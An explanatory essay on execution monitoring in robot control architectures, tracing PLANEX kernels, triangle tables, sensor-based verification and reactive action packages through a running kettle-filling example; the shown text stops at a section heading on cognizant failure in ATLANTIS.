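# Execution monitoring in three-layer robot architectures, and what it teaches about language-model planners

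## The three layers and the problem of checking effects

A three-layer architecture divides a robot's control software into three programs that run at the same time but at different speeds. The planner, at the top, searches for a course of action. The sequencer, in the middle, carries out routine procedures and records what has happened. The skill layer, at the bottom, turns sensor readings into motor commands. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures*, at least three research groups came to this design more or less independently around 1990, and it became the de facto standard for mobile robots in the years that followed.

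Execution monitoring means comparing what happens while a plan runs with what should happen, so that the robot can respond to a difference. Robots need it because physical actions often fail. Grippers slip, wheels spin, and doors turn out to be locked. The designer of a three-layer robot has to decide which of the three programs makes the comparison. The choice is awkward because the sensors, the record of the task and the reasons for it are in different layers.

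### What each layer does

A skill is one loop from sensors to motors, such as following a wall or driving towards a point while avoiding collisions. Gat, who calls this layer the controller, requires every pass through a loop to finish within a short, fixed time, because the motion becomes unstable if corrections come late. Each skill also works only in particular situations. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues, 1995) describes 3T, a three-layer system used, in whole or in part, on more than half a dozen robots. One of its examples is a skill for grasping a handle, which fails unless the robot is standing in front of one.

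The sequencer gets the robot in front of the handle by switching skills on and off and supplying their parameters, such as a place to drive to. It can't rely on a fixed list of skills, because any skill may end in something other than the intended result, so it chooses its next step based on the situation and what has happened so far. For example, the 3T sequencer has two methods for docking with a spacecraft. It checks its memory for whether the hull is ferrous, and activates a magnetic attachment if it is and a gripper if it isn't. It then waits for the skill layer to signal that the robot has docked, and adds that fact to its memory. It does not search through possible futures, which Gat rules out for this layer because a search usually takes too long relative to how fast the surroundings change.

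The planner, which Gat calls the deliberator, does the search. In 3T it takes a goal, such as inspecting several sites on a space station, and works out an order of large steps: go to the camera site, attach, unload the repaired camera, detach. The sequencer fills in the details, so the planner doesn't need to reason about thrusters and bolts, and it doesn't see them. When the sequencer has no more goals to execute, the planner's side of 3T queries the sequencer's memory to update its picture of the situation, and only then issues the next steps. Gat calls a computation slow if the robot may change skills several times before the computation finishes.

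Designs differ over which layer is in charge. In 3T, the planner usually hands tasks down. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer starts and stops the planner's computations and uses the resulting plan as advice. *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* (Gat, 1992) reports tests of ATLANTIS on a prototype Mars rover.

### Why three: the role of stored state

Gat's case for exactly three layers starts from the problems with two older designs. In the sense-plan-act design, dominant until the mid-1980s, information flowed one way, from sensors to a world model, then to a planner that turned the model into a plan, and finally to an executor that ran the plan much as a computer runs a program. The world could change during planning. Worse, if one step came out wrong, the executor went on to the next step even though it no longer fit the situation. Gat calls the result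 "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

Rodney Brooks's Subsumption architecture of 1986 instead kept as little memory as possible, on the principle that the robot can always look at the world again. Subsumption robots were quick, but they relied on what their sensors could detect at that moment. A sonar pulse that hits a smooth wall at an angle bounces away from the robot, so the wall disappears from the readings, and a robot with no memory of the wall may drive into it.

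Gat sees all of these as problems with stored state, meaning what the software keeps in memory from one moment to the next. A plan is stored state about the future, and a world model is stored state about the present or the past. Even the counter that marks the next step of a plan is stored state, because it encodes the expectation that the earlier steps worked. When stored state no longer matches the world, the robot acts on false information, but without any stored state it can't use what it sensed a second ago. The three-layer architecture therefore puts algorithms that keep no state in the skill layer, those that keep a memory of the past in the sequencer, and those that make predictions about the future in the planner.

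Some risk remains even after this sorting. Gat (1993), in *On the Role of Stored Internal State*, had already argued that stored state always contains implicit predictions. For example, a robot that remembers a wall is predicting that the wall is still there. So Gat advises storing only what is predictable, which mostly means abstract facts, and leaving immediate control to local sensing. Gat adds that the robot needs a mechanism to detect failures and recover from them. Execution monitoring is therefore part of the argument for the layers from the start, because abstraction makes stale memory less common but does not eliminate it.

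The sorting is looser in practice than it sounds. Gat presents it as an observation about which algorithms had worked on real robots, with no theory behind it, and grants that a planner fast enough for its surroundings could go in the bottom layer. "No state" also means very little state, which expires soon. Gat's own robot Alfred, built on a commercial base and entered in a 1993 competition, had a wall-following skill that remembered the last known distance to the wall, threw out any sonar reading much greater than that, and stopped the robot after two metres without a valid reading.

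### Preconditions, effects and discrepancies

Suppose a household robot fills a kettle at a tap, sets the kettle on its base, switches it on and leaves. The kettle is old and has no automatic cut-off.

A precondition must be true before an action, and an effect is what the action should make true. *ConditionNET* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a person pouring juice, who checks beforehand that there is a bottle in hand and a cup on the table, and afterwards that the juice is in the cup and nothing has spilled. When the robot at the tap fills the kettle, one precondition is that the kettle is under the spout, and the effect is that the kettle holds enough water.

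A discrepancy is a difference between the expected and the observed state of the world. Discrepancies would occur even if the programmer were very careful. Fritz's survey *Execution Monitoring* (2005) traces many of them to the qualification problem, which John McCarthy identified in 1977. The problem is that nobody can state all the conditions under which an action has its intended effect. Turning a tap's handle produces water only if the mains supply is on, the handle has not worn loose from its spindle, the pipe has not frozen, and so on. Other discrepancies come from outside events, such as a person moving the kettle.

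De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski define execution monitoring in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* as the robot's process of observing the world for discrepancies with its internal representation, and recovering from them. Fritz also includes replanning. Thielscher remarks in *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* that no definition is generally accepted. For a layered robot, it helps to distinguish detection from recovery, because one layer may detect a discrepancy that only another can repair.

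### Three things a monitor can check

The simplest check is whether an effect occurred. In *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008) describe such a check for unmanned helicopters that deliver relief supplies, a mission they ran in simulation with the real flight software. The helicopter lifts boxes with an electromagnet. After the command to attach a box, the monitor requires the box to be attached within five seconds and then to stay attached for at least one second, in case the magnet catches it briefly and loses it again.

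A condition that an action achieves may later stop holding, so the system has to keep checking it. The same helicopter should hold the box until it deliberately lets go, but the box may fall halfway through the flight, long after the attach action has ended in success. A single check at the end of that action would miss the fall. *PDDL2.1* (2011), which extends a standard planning language to actions that take time, makes a similar distinction between conditions that apply at one point of an action and conditions that must hold throughout it. The language of an earlier planner, TGP, did not make this distinction and required every precondition that the action did not itself undo to stay true until the action ended.

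A monitor can also check whether the rest of the plan will still work. In *Planning and acting in the real world*, Lascarides distinguishes this plan monitoring from action monitoring, which checks only whether the next action is feasible. With action monitoring alone, the robot continues until it reaches an action it can't perform. If someone has taken away the kettle's base, the robot fills the kettle and carries it across the kitchen before detecting the problem. Plan monitoring can detect the problem while the robot is still at the tap. It can also detect helpful changes, such as when somebody has already filled the kettle.

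By looking ahead, the robot can also work out which discrepancies to ignore. Fritz notes that in the artificial problems of the planning literature almost any discrepancy matters, because the model contains only features that bear on the task. In real surroundings, measured values are always slightly off, and most unexpected events have nothing to do with the task. If a kettle stands a centimetre to the left of where the robot expected it, replanning would be a waste.

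### Four faults with the kettle

The errand can go wrong in at least four ways, and they call for different checks.

1. The gripper slips on the tap handle and no water flows. This is a missing effect, and a look at the water level after filling would reveal it.
2. The kettle overflows while filling. The effect is there, since the kettle holds enough water, so a check at the end that asks only for enough water passes. What the robot violated was a condition on the way, that the water stay below the rim.
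3. The robot closes the tap, but the tap keeps dripping, and the drips land on an electrical socket. The handle is in the closed position, the kettle is full, and every later step of the plan will work. The drip is a side effect that no description of the action lists.
4. Nobody switches the kettle off. Each action in the plan achieved what it should have, and the plan lacks one action.

The slipped handle and the overflow depart from a reasonable description of filling a kettle. With the drip and the unattended kettle, the kitchen can become dangerous while the world still matches the plan, so a monitor that only compares the world with the plan would not detect the danger. It would need a requirement from outside the plan, such as that water stay away from sockets or that no heater run in an empty room.

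### Which layer should check

The skill layer can check the effects of an action quickly, but only against what its programmer built into it about the task. It has the freshest sensor data and can react before a cup overflows, and Gat asks skills to detect their own failures, a rule known as cognizant failure. Sliwowski and Lee describe a failure that a skill could miss, in which a robot told to pick up the apple juice grasps the orange juice. The gripper has closed and the force sensor registers a load, so by internal sensing alone the action succeeded. Alfred's obstacle avoidance had a milder form of the same limit. The skill turned the robot away from an obstacle on one side, but when the obstacle was straight ahead, the skill layer had no reason to prefer left or right, so the robot did not turn and the sequencer had to choose.

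Better sensors narrow this gap but don't close it. Sliwowski and Lee's monitor uses a camera and a description of the action, so it can tell the bottles apart. But it suspends its checks during the core of an action such as pouring, when the images can be ambiguous. On the kettle errand, it would check before and after the kettle is filled, but not during the filling, when the overflow happens.

Unlike the skill, the planner has a representation of why an empty kettle matters, because its plan connects filling the kettle with boiling the water. But it receives little information about what happens during execution, and receives it late. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* describes a delivery robot whose top layer receives only one fact from below, whether the robot has arrived at its target. The lower layer stops trying after 200 steps, and in the example program the top layer then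 moves on to the next location whether or not the robot arrived. The program is deliberately simple, and a better one would at least use the arrival report. Even then, "not arrived" would not distinguish a blocked corridor from a slow motor. A planner that had to work out a response to the overflow would also probably finish too late to keep water off the floor.

That leaves the sequencer, which has a memory of the task and gets signals from the skills as they run. It can check that the kettle is full if someone has written that check into the procedure. But Bonasso and colleagues concede that the sequencer and the skill layer together are not efficient at reasoning about the consequences of a task. Working out that a drip near a socket is a hazard requires the kind of looking ahead that Gat excludes from the middle layer because it is too slow.

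Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and colleagues (2024), in *A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots*, describe a general trade-off in which higher layers work with coarser facts over longer spans of time. They conclude that higher layers must verify the successes that lower layers report. In their example, a factory robot drops a workpiece while inserting it into a machine, and the skill, with its limited sensing, reports success. The error is discovered because the next processing step needs the workpiece and visibly fails without it. The kettle errand has no such check, because an empty kettle sits on its base and switches on just as well as a full one. The robot would complete the errand and leave an element heating in air.

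Their system has another weakness, which relates to Gat's point about stored state. When it dispatches an action, it checks the starting and lasting conditions against its stored knowledge of the world. If that knowledge already contains the false report, the check passes. Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that an inconsistent store can compromise every later decision, and they propose having each layer monitor and diagnose with what it has and pass the results up and down. Their prototype, which ran in a robot logistics competition, used mostly separate mechanisms at each level. Because the robot often remained uncertain about its true situation, it had to recover aggressively and may have abandoned good situations along with bad ones.

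Kvarnström and colleagues propose a simpler division, in which the low-level code of each action handles checks that need tight integration with a control loop, and a separate, higher monitor checks conditions that span several actions. The higher monitor also saves programming the same check into each action. On the kettle errand, the filling skill would check for overflow, since it can close the tap at once. The higher monitor would check that no heater is running in an empty room, because that rule has to outlast every action in the plan. Neither would cover the dripping tap until someone writes a condition about the socket.

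## Checking a plan against expected states, 1971–1986

Shakey was a battery-powered vehicle with a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) used it around 1970 to study how a robot could make plans and carry them out. One program, STRIPS, searched for a sequence of actions, and another, PLANEX, executed it. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, gives execution its own program because actions may fail, and inaccurate sensor data and mechanical tolerances add further errors. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, concludes more generally that a robot must monitor its plan if its software can't fully model its surroundings.

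In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) reject making a new plan after every action as too slow, though they concede that it would remove many of the problems. In their experiments, STRIPS took between 3 and 14 minutes to produce plans of four to seven actions when it could not reuse earlier plans, even though the laboratory had only seven rooms, which the software described in about 160 logical statements. PLANEX therefore had to work out from the existing plan what the robot should do next.

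### Kernels

STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions, the statements it adds to the world model, and the statements it deletes. While planning, STRIPS proves that each action's preconditions will hold when its turn comes, and that the goal will hold at the end. PLANEX takes the record of statements used in those proofs and computes a kernel for each step, the conditions that must hold before that step for the rest of the plan to work.

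The computation runs backwards from the goal. The last kernel is simply the set of statements that prove the goal. To get the kernel of an earlier step, PLANEX takes the kernel after it, removes whatever the step itself adds, and puts in the step's preconditions. If Pᵢ stands for the preconditions of step i and Aᵢ for what it adds, the rule is

Kᵢ = Pᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ).

Suppose the household robot stands at the tap with the kettle in its gripper and has a plan of three steps. Filling requires that the robot hold the kettle and that the tap have water, and it makes the kettle full. Placing requires that the robot hold the kettle and that the base be there. It puts the kettle on the base and ends the robot's hold. Switching on requires that the kettle be on the base and that the base have power, and it turns the heater on. The goal is a full kettle on its base with the heater on. The four kernels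 are:

- **Goal (K₄):** the kettle is full, the kettle is on the base, the heater is on.
- **Switch on (K₃):** the kettle is full, the kettle is on the base, the base has power.
- **Place (K₂):** the kettle is full, the robot holds the kettle, the base is there, the base has power.
- **Fill (K₁):** the robot holds the kettle, the tap has water, the base is there, the base has power.

The kernel for switching on includes a full kettle, although the switch works just as well on an empty one. This condition comes from the goal, and the rule carries it back because switching on doesn't add water. The kernel for filling likewise includes the base, so testing kernels is a form of plan monitoring.

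Before every action, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal kernel. If the goal kernel is true, PLANEX stops and reports success. Otherwise, it executes the step that belongs to the first true kernel it finds. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS to generate a new plan.

When everything goes well, the robot fills the kettle, places it and switches it on, in that order. If someone tips the water out while the robot is still holding the kettle, the kernels for the goal, switching on and placing are all false, because they require a full kettle. The kernel for filling is still true, so the robot fills the kettle again. If someone had handed the robot a full kettle at the start, the kernel for placing would have been true, and the robot would have skipped filling it.

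If someone empties the kettle after the robot has put it on the base, no kernel is true, because the robot is no longer holding the kettle. PLANEX then gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal. One new action, picking up the kettle, makes the kernel for filling true, and the robot can resume the original plan from that step. Fikes expected such short repairs to be common.

### The triangle table

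Testing a kernel took a search by a theorem prover, which was slow. But kernels overlap, so PLANEX stores them all in one table and proves each entry at most once per search. For the kettle, the table looks like this:

| Needed for | True at the start | Added by filling | Added by placing | Added by switching on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | robot holds kettle; tap has water | | | |
| Place | robot holds kettle; base is there | none | | |
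| Switch on | base has power | none | kettle on base | |
| Goal | none | kettle full | kettle on base | heater on |

Each kernel is a rectangle that starts in the bottom left corner. The kernel for switching on, for instance, consists of the bottom two rows without the last column. PLANEX searches roughly from left to right and from bottom to top. With the water spilled, it soon fails to prove "kettle full" in the bottom row. That entry belongs to three of the four kernels, so the failure eliminates all three and leaves only the kernel for filling to test. Fikes and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that no other search order guaranteed to find the latest true kernel would test fewer entries on average.

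The 1972 version also replaced some of the specific objects in a plan with variables. If Shakey found the door between the second and third rooms of its route locked, PLANEX could rerun the first part of the plan with a different room filled in, and reach the third room that way. Fikes and colleagues describe this as a modest amount of replanning, and it did not require calling STRIPS.

### Who detected the trouble on Shakey

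Fikes traces the whole scheme through an anticipated run in which Shakey has to push three boxes together. The robot's model puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box that stands in the way, and shows a closed door as open.

Shakey sets off towards the first box and bumps into the unknown one. The driving routine backs the robot away, takes a picture, adds the obstacle to the model and returns control to PLANEX. The same kernel is still true, so PLANEX runs the driving routine again, which now plans a path around the obstacle. Shakey arrives where the first box should be but touches nothing, so the routine takes another picture and corrects the box's position in the model. The first box is already next to the second, so PLANEX skips the push. When Shakey reaches the closed door, no kernel is true any more, so STRIPS finds a detour through another room that makes the kernel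 of the original plan's last step true. PLANEX carries out the detour and then that last step.

The driving routine detects that the world differs from the model, PLANEX determines how the difference affects the plan, and STRIPS repairs the plan if necessary. This separation of detection from response is close to the division that the three-layer designs would later make. However, PLANEX proves its kernels from the stored model without observing the world itself, so it relies on the routines to correct that model.

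If the tap handle slips and the filling routine records a full kettle anyway, the kernel for placing appears true, so PLANEX continues to the end and reports success. PLANEX also does not detect an overflow during filling, because it tests kernels only between actions.

Wrong descriptions of actions cause a different failure. Fritz points out that PLANEX may repeat an action forever if the action doesn't have the effect its description lists. Suppose the water mains are off, and the filling routine correctly reports an empty kettle but leaves "the tap has water" in the model. The kernel for filling stays true and PLANEX's algorithm doesn't count attempts, so the robot keeps trying to fill the kettle. In Fikes's example, repetition helped only because the first attempt had added the obstacle to the model.

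PLANEX would never test for the dripping tap, even if its model were perfect and included the drip. Kernels contain only statements that the planner's proofs used, and none of the four includes a drip or a wet socket. The designer could add "the socket is dry" to the goal. No action in the plan adds that statement, so the backward rule would never remove it, and it would appear in all four kernels. This repair is easy, but it works only for hazards that somebody has thought of. PLANEX also stops testing when the goal is reached, which is when the unattended kettle becomes dangerous, with the heater on and every goal condition satisfied.

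### Turning conditions into sensor readings

Later monitors still had to turn sensor readings into logical statements. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes the monitor for SIPE, another SRI planner. The monitor avoided this problem by assuming that new information arrived as logical statements. SIPE did more with that information than PLANEX did. According to Fritz, it recorded how long each effect in the plan had to last and which assumptions the planner had made. When one of these failed, it could apply eight rules to modify the plan, and then handed the result back to the planner to fill any gaps.

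*Generating Perception Requests and Expectations to Verify the Execution of Plans* (Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi, 1986) describes GRIPE, a program that analyses a plan, inserts requests for perception into it, and generates the sensor values the robot should read if all is well. In this expectation-based verification, the robot treats the plan as succeeding if its readings match those values during execution.

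In the kettle errand, the precondition that the kettle is under the spout would become a request for a camera image before the tap opens. The effect that the kettle is full would become a request to read the force on the robot's wrist after filling, along with the force expected from a kettle and a litre of water. If the handle slips, the measured force is lower than expected, and the robot has evidence of a problem that the filling routine did not report.

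A robot can't measure everything after every action, so its program has to select what to check. Doyle and colleagues implemented GRIPE as part of the monitor for an experimental robot, and discussed rules for limiting the number of checks and varying them with the context. *Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Plan Execution* (Lam, Doshi and colleagues, 1988) describes a related system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The system, Telerobot, was a laboratory prototype for servicing satellites, with three arms and four cameras. Its execution monitor examined only the sensors directly relevant to the current action and logged the rest. The monitor raised an alarm when a relevant reading left its valid range, for example when a gripper that should have been closed was open.

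The alarm alone did not identify the fault. A high force reading might mean that a moving arm had hit an obstacle, or that a stationary arm was trying to lift something immovable. Lam and colleagues therefore used the plan to interpret the reading. Their diagnostic program worked out what the robot had been doing, then simulated the plan to find the source of the fault, which could be an earlier action whose failure had gone undetected.

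Checking only the sensors relevant to an action saves effort, but it makes side effects harder to detect. While the robot is placing the kettle on its base, a moisture sensor by the socket is irrelevant to the action, so Telerobot's rule would log its reading without raising an alarm. Atkinson's *Telerobot Task Planning and Reasoning* treats detecting unexpected events as a capability Telerobot would need in addition to checking intended effects. Doyle later tried to choose sensors by their consequences. *Causal Simulation and Sensor Planning in Predictive Monitoring* proposes simulating a causal model of the monitored system, both to predict sensor readings and to estimate which events matter most.

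### When the planner is too slow

By the mid-1980s several researchers had concluded that robots needed a different way of executing plans. Gat writes that research until then had focused almost entirely on planning and world modelling, because execution seemed easy by comparison. He criticises the sense-plan-act design for using a counter that marks the next step whether or not the last one worked. This criticism applies only partly to PLANEX, which worked out its place in the plan afresh before each action instead of keeping a counter. The driving routines also sent corrections back to the model.

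Gat's other objection, that the world may change while the planner is still working, applies fully to PLANEX. Whenever no kernel was true, PLANEX had to wait for STRIPS to find a new plan. A search of several minutes was acceptable in a laboratory where boxes stayed where they were, but in a busy kitchen, someone might move the kettle again before the new plan was ready. PLANEX could detect from the kernels that the new plan was out of date, but its only remedy would be another search. If the surroundings change faster than the planner can plan, good monitoring only helps the robot detect sooner that it has no usable plan.

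In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) did not count a robot as reactive if it followed a plan without verifying that its operations had their intended effects. Kaelbling considered such behaviour acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings. PLANEX went some way towards meeting this standard, but a reactive robot also had to respond to changes that its plan had not caused.

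In the same year, Georgeff and Lansky granted in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* that existing systems usually monitored their plans and returned to the planner when an expected effect was missing. But they objected that planners searched through enormous numbers of possibilities and finished planning before the robot did anything, however urgent the situation. Planners also settled details too early, since a traveller going to the airport learns much of what they need to know, such as which lane to take, only on the road. Most systems couldn't react in time to a new situation while carrying out a plan, let alone while making one, and although a robot could replan for its existing goal, it couldn't drop that goal for a more important one.

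Georgeff and Lansky's example is a robot on a space station fetching a wrench when a warning light shows that a jet has malfunctioned. The plan for fetching the wrench is still sound, and every kernel that PLANEX might test would allow the robot to continue, but the robot should stop. In their alternative, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), each stored procedure has a condition describing when it is useful, so a new belief in the database can activate a procedure, even one that serves none of the robot's current goals. They tested PRS on SRI's robot Flakey, on both navigation and handling malfunctions in a space station scenario.

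A procedure of this kind could respond to the dripping tap. Its condition would be water near a socket, and its steps would be to cut the power and call someone, whatever the kettle plan required at that moment. The programmer would still have to think of the hazard in advance, and a sensor would have to detect the water. But the response would no longer have to wait for a search, nor would the condition have to appear in the plan.

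## Reactive action packages: the success test inside the task, 1987–1989

Each stored procedure in PRS has a condition that describes when to use it. In the same year, *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains* (Firby, 1987) proposed the reactive action package, or RAP, a stored procedure built around a condition for when to stop. A RAP describes one task, with a success test for whether the task is finished and several methods for doing it in different situations.

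A program called the interpreter runs the packages. It keeps working on a task until the task's success test is true, so it must check the result before moving on, and it tries again if the result is missing. Firby claimed that this loop handles both execution monitoring and replanning, so neither needs its own module.

Three years later, *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990) presented five short statements on how robots should use plans. Richard Alterman objects that the older arrangement, a planner followed by a separate execution monitor, generally failed to provide for contingencies. Phil Agre traces the difficulty to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book that mixed two accounts of what a plan is. An agent that executes whole plans behaves in an orderly way but can hardly adapt. If it instead assembles its plan as it goes, it can adapt, but the plan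 no longer explains why its behaviour is orderly. Agre counts Firby among the researchers looking for a workable combination.

In his panel statement, Firby argues that a planner can't know in advance every movement and sensor reading a task will require, because it can't keep a complete and detailed model of the situations ahead. The planner should therefore supply only a "sketchy" plan, a list of tasks, and leave the details until the robot is in the situation. Those details include sensing. A RAP system decides which sensors to use during the task, whereas GRIPE inserted its requests for perception into the plan before the robot moved.

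### The interpreter, step by step

Besides its success test, which the 1990 statement calls a satisfaction test, each task has a window of activity, the period during which it is in force. Each of its methods has a context, the conditions under which that method is appropriate. The interpreter works as follows:

1. It selects a task from its agenda, the list of tasks the robot still has to do.
2. It evaluates the task's success test against RAP memory, the robot's stored beliefs about the world. If the test is true, the task is finished.
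3. If the test is false, it compares the context of each method with RAP memory and chooses a method that fits.
4. It runs the subtasks of that method. A subtask may have a success test and methods of its own, in which case the interpreter treats it in the same way. At the bottom are primitive actions, such as closing the gripper, which go to the robot's control software.
5. When the subtasks have ended, it evaluates the success test of the original task again. If the test is still false, it chooses a method again.

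Reaching the end of a method therefore doesn't finish a task. Suppose the kettle's lid is shut and the water runs off it into the sink. The robot has opened and closed the tap, and both subtasks pass their own tests. But the parent task requires a full kettle, so if the robot has weighed the kettle, the interpreter finds the task unfinished.

A task can also become unfinished again. The interpreter may run a task as often as needed to keep its success test true within the window of activity. If somebody empties the kettle while the filling task is still active, and the robot senses that the kettle is empty, the interpreter runs the task again.

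A success test checks fewer conditions than a PLANEX kernel, because a programmer writes it by hand for one task and leaves out what later steps need. If the kettle's base is missing, the robot still fills the kettle and the interpreter marks that task as finished. The problem appears only when the robot tries to put the kettle down. But the robot usually doesn't have to wait for a search, because after most setbacks the interpreter only evaluates one test and a few contexts.

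### The docking package

Bonasso and colleagues give a small package for choosing between a magnet and a gripper when docking with a spacecraft. The table below shows it next to a package that a programmer might write for the kettle. The table omits the lines that make the docking package wait for a signal from the skill layer, which belong to a later version of the system.

| | Docking with a spacecraft | Filling the kettle |
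|---|---|---|
| Success test | the robot is docked at the site | the kettle is full |
| A method and its context | if the hull is ferrous: approach the site, attach with the magnet | if the tap has water: hold the kettle under the spout, open the tap, close the tap |
| An alternative and its context | if the hull is not ferrous: approach the site, attach with the gripper | if the jug has water: pour from the jug into the kettle |

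The docking test does not refer to the magnet or the gripper, so the caller can request docking without any information about the hull, and a programmer can add a third way of attaching without changing the test. The site is a variable, so one package serves every site. If the robot is already docked at the requested site, the test is true immediately and no method runs.

Both docking methods begin by approaching the site. If approaching is a task with its own success test, a second attempt takes little extra work. When the magnet fails to hold, the robot is still at the site, so the approach task already passes its test and the interpreter goes straight to the magnet.

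The two contexts are opposites, so exactly one method always fits, which limits recovery. If memory wrongly lists an aluminium hull as ferrous, the interpreter chooses the magnet every time and will try the gripper only after something removes the false entry. The contexts for the kettle, however, overlap because the tap and the jug may both have water, so the interpreter can switch to the jug when the tap fails.

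The word "not" also needs care. If the interpreter treats a missing entry as false, a robot that has never examined the hull will use the gripper. That may be a sensible default, but the programmer has to choose it deliberately.

### When every method fails

A robot that retries until it succeeds may never stop. Firby (1993), in *Interfacing the RAP System to Real-Time Control*, lists the ways a task can end without success. A task fails with the result "no method" if no context fits. It also fails if one of its preconditions is not met, or if the interpreter declares a futile loop after trying each method a set number of times without success. The 1993 version added time limits and let programmers set the number of attempts for each task instead of using the interpreter's default.

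If the water mains were off, PLANEX might never have stopped, but a RAP interpreter would try the tap, find the kettle still empty, and at some point pour from the jug instead. If the jug were empty too, the context of the jug method would not fit, the interpreter would run out of attempts at the tap, and the filling task would fail. The failure would then pass to the task that had asked for a full kettle. If that task were making tea, it might have another method, such as heating a cup of bottled water in the microwave. Firby describes the rules for passing results upward as "somewhat arcane", and adds in a footnote that this almost certainly means they are wrong.

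If the task at the top of the hierarchy fails, the package library has no more methods to try. Firby's 1990 claim that separate replanning becomes unnecessary is therefore too strong. It holds only for failures that a programmer has anticipated by writing a suitable method. Other failures still require a new course of action, which 3T later used a planner to find.

The limit on attempts is crude because it doesn't distinguish failures that another try might fix from those it can't. Trying again makes sense when a handle slips, but a second try at the tap is useless when the water mains are off. Firby calls the adjustable limit "a hack" that stands in for the better understanding of the situation a good planner would supply.

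### How well it worked

Firby's own summaries offer little evidence for the original system. Neither the abstract of the 1987 paper nor Firby's 1990 statement, a year after the thesis, gives an experimental result. In the 1990 statement, Firby claimed only that the system "appears" to be an effective way of coping with real sensors, real motors and incomplete knowledge. By 1993 Firby thought the basic system worked quite well but was difficult to use on real robots, because it assumed that control consists of discrete actions performed one after another and that only those actions update memory.

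The robots that Bonasso and colleagues describe ran the later version. One of them, at NASA's Johnson Space Center, spent thirty or forty minutes searching a laboratory for people in shirts of particular colours, up to four in all. The researchers often tricked it by showing the colour and then hiding it. The robot stopped, investigated, and resumed its search when it couldn't find the colour. This is good evidence that packages can recover from a setback that the robot's sensors detect. But Bonasso and colleagues give no success rates, and a vanished colour is much easier to detect than an action that wrongly appears to have worked.

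### The test reads memory, not the world

The interpreter evaluates a success test against RAP memory rather than by sensing the world, because a robot needs facts that it can't sense at the moment. *Symbolic Action, Behavioral Control and Active Vision* (Firby and Swain, 1991) describes a robot that has stored the fact that a white hamster is in a particular box. When somebody asks for a hamster, the robot can go to the right box without seeing the animal first. Similarly, if the kettle's sides are metal, a camera across the room can't show the water level, so the test has to rely on an entry in memory that the kettle is full.

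The source of the entry is therefore crucial. Firby explains that in the original system, memory was changed only by handlers, the pieces of code that carried out primitive actions or operated sensors. The tasks and the interpreter could only read memory.

Suppose the gripper slips on the tap handle. The robot's wrist still turns through the correct angle, so the handler for opening the tap records that the tap is open. After the usual time, the wrist turns back, and the handler for closing the tap records that the tap is closed and the kettle is full. The interpreter evaluates the success test, finds the record that the kettle is full, and ends the task. A second attempt might well have worked, but because the test has passed, the interpreter doesn't make one, and the robot puts the empty kettle on its base and switches it on.

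PLANEX was open to the same mistake. Putting the success test inside the task guarantees a check, but doesn't make it independent of the action. Here, the code that carried out the action also produced the entry that confirmed it.

A programmer can fix this case by adding a subtask that weighs the kettle after the tap closes. The tap handlers would then record only the position of the handle, and the entry about the water would come from the scale. If the interpreter found no full kettle in memory, it would try again. But the programmer has to include such a measurement in every method that needs one.

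The division of labour between handlers and tasks caused a subtler problem. The handler that opens a tap runs in the same way whether the robot is filling a kettle or rinsing a sponge, so it can safely record that the tap is open, but not that a kettle is full. The filling task has enough information to record that the kettle is full, because it has just put the kettle under the spout, but tasks couldn't write to memory.

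Firby gives the example of a robot that can grasp a cup by wrapping its hand around it or by pinching the rim. Touch sensors in the palm may confirm the first grip, but the second requires sensors in the fingertips, so no single success condition fits the action "grasp the cup". Firby concluded that the original scheme was too simple, and the 1993 revision let tasks update memory as well.

Handlers were a reasonable place to start. When an action has a clear goal and can detect its own success and failure, its handler can record the change in the world directly. It can also draw different conclusions from different kinds of failure, which Firby considers critical to keeping memory useful. In the docking example, a handler might detect that the magnet had touched the hull squarely and still not held. If it then deleted the entry that the hull is ferrous, the interpreter would choose the gripper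 on its next pass instead of trying the magnet again.

An entry may also be correct when the handler writes it but become false later. If someone empties the kettle while the robot is in another room, no handler runs, so the entry stays. The next time someone asks for tea, the success test for filling the kettle passes before any method has run, so the robot doesn't fill it. The robot at the Johnson Space Center ran a comparable risk. It kept a record of where it had searched so that it wouldn't look in the same place twice. This saves time only as long as nobody walks into a place the robot has already searched.

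A wrong entry can also make the robot do work that is already done. If somebody has filled the kettle and memory still lists it as empty, the interpreter turns on the tap and floods the counter. Retrying a failed grasp usually takes only a few seconds, but retrying a pour that has already succeeded can do damage each time until the attempts run out. If filling were a primitive action, the interpreter would not detect the overflow, because the original system was designed on the assumption that it could safely pause while such an action ran.

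A programmer could handle the unattended heater with a standing task that stays active all day. Its success test would check whether the heater is off or somebody is in the kitchen, and its method would switch the heater off. This improves on PLANEX, which stopped testing once it had reached the goal. But the test would be only as accurate as the system's record of who is in the kitchen, so another task would have to keep checking the room.

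The dripping tap is harder to handle because no task checks for it. Even with the 1993 memory revision, Firby accepted that the system would miss a truly unexpected event unless it directly affected a task under way. Firby had set out to do without a separate monitor, but eventually wanted a separate "understanding" system to keep the monitor's facts accurate. Ideally, the RAP system would simply record what it did, and the understanding system would combine that record with every other source of information to work out what was happening in the world.

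## Skills that report their own success and failure, 1990–1993

If the code that drives the motors records the tap as open whenever the wrist has turned, the sequencer cannot detect that the handle slipped. Around 1990, designers began explicitly requiring skills to detect their own failures, though not to succeed every time.

### Cognizant failure in ATLANTIS

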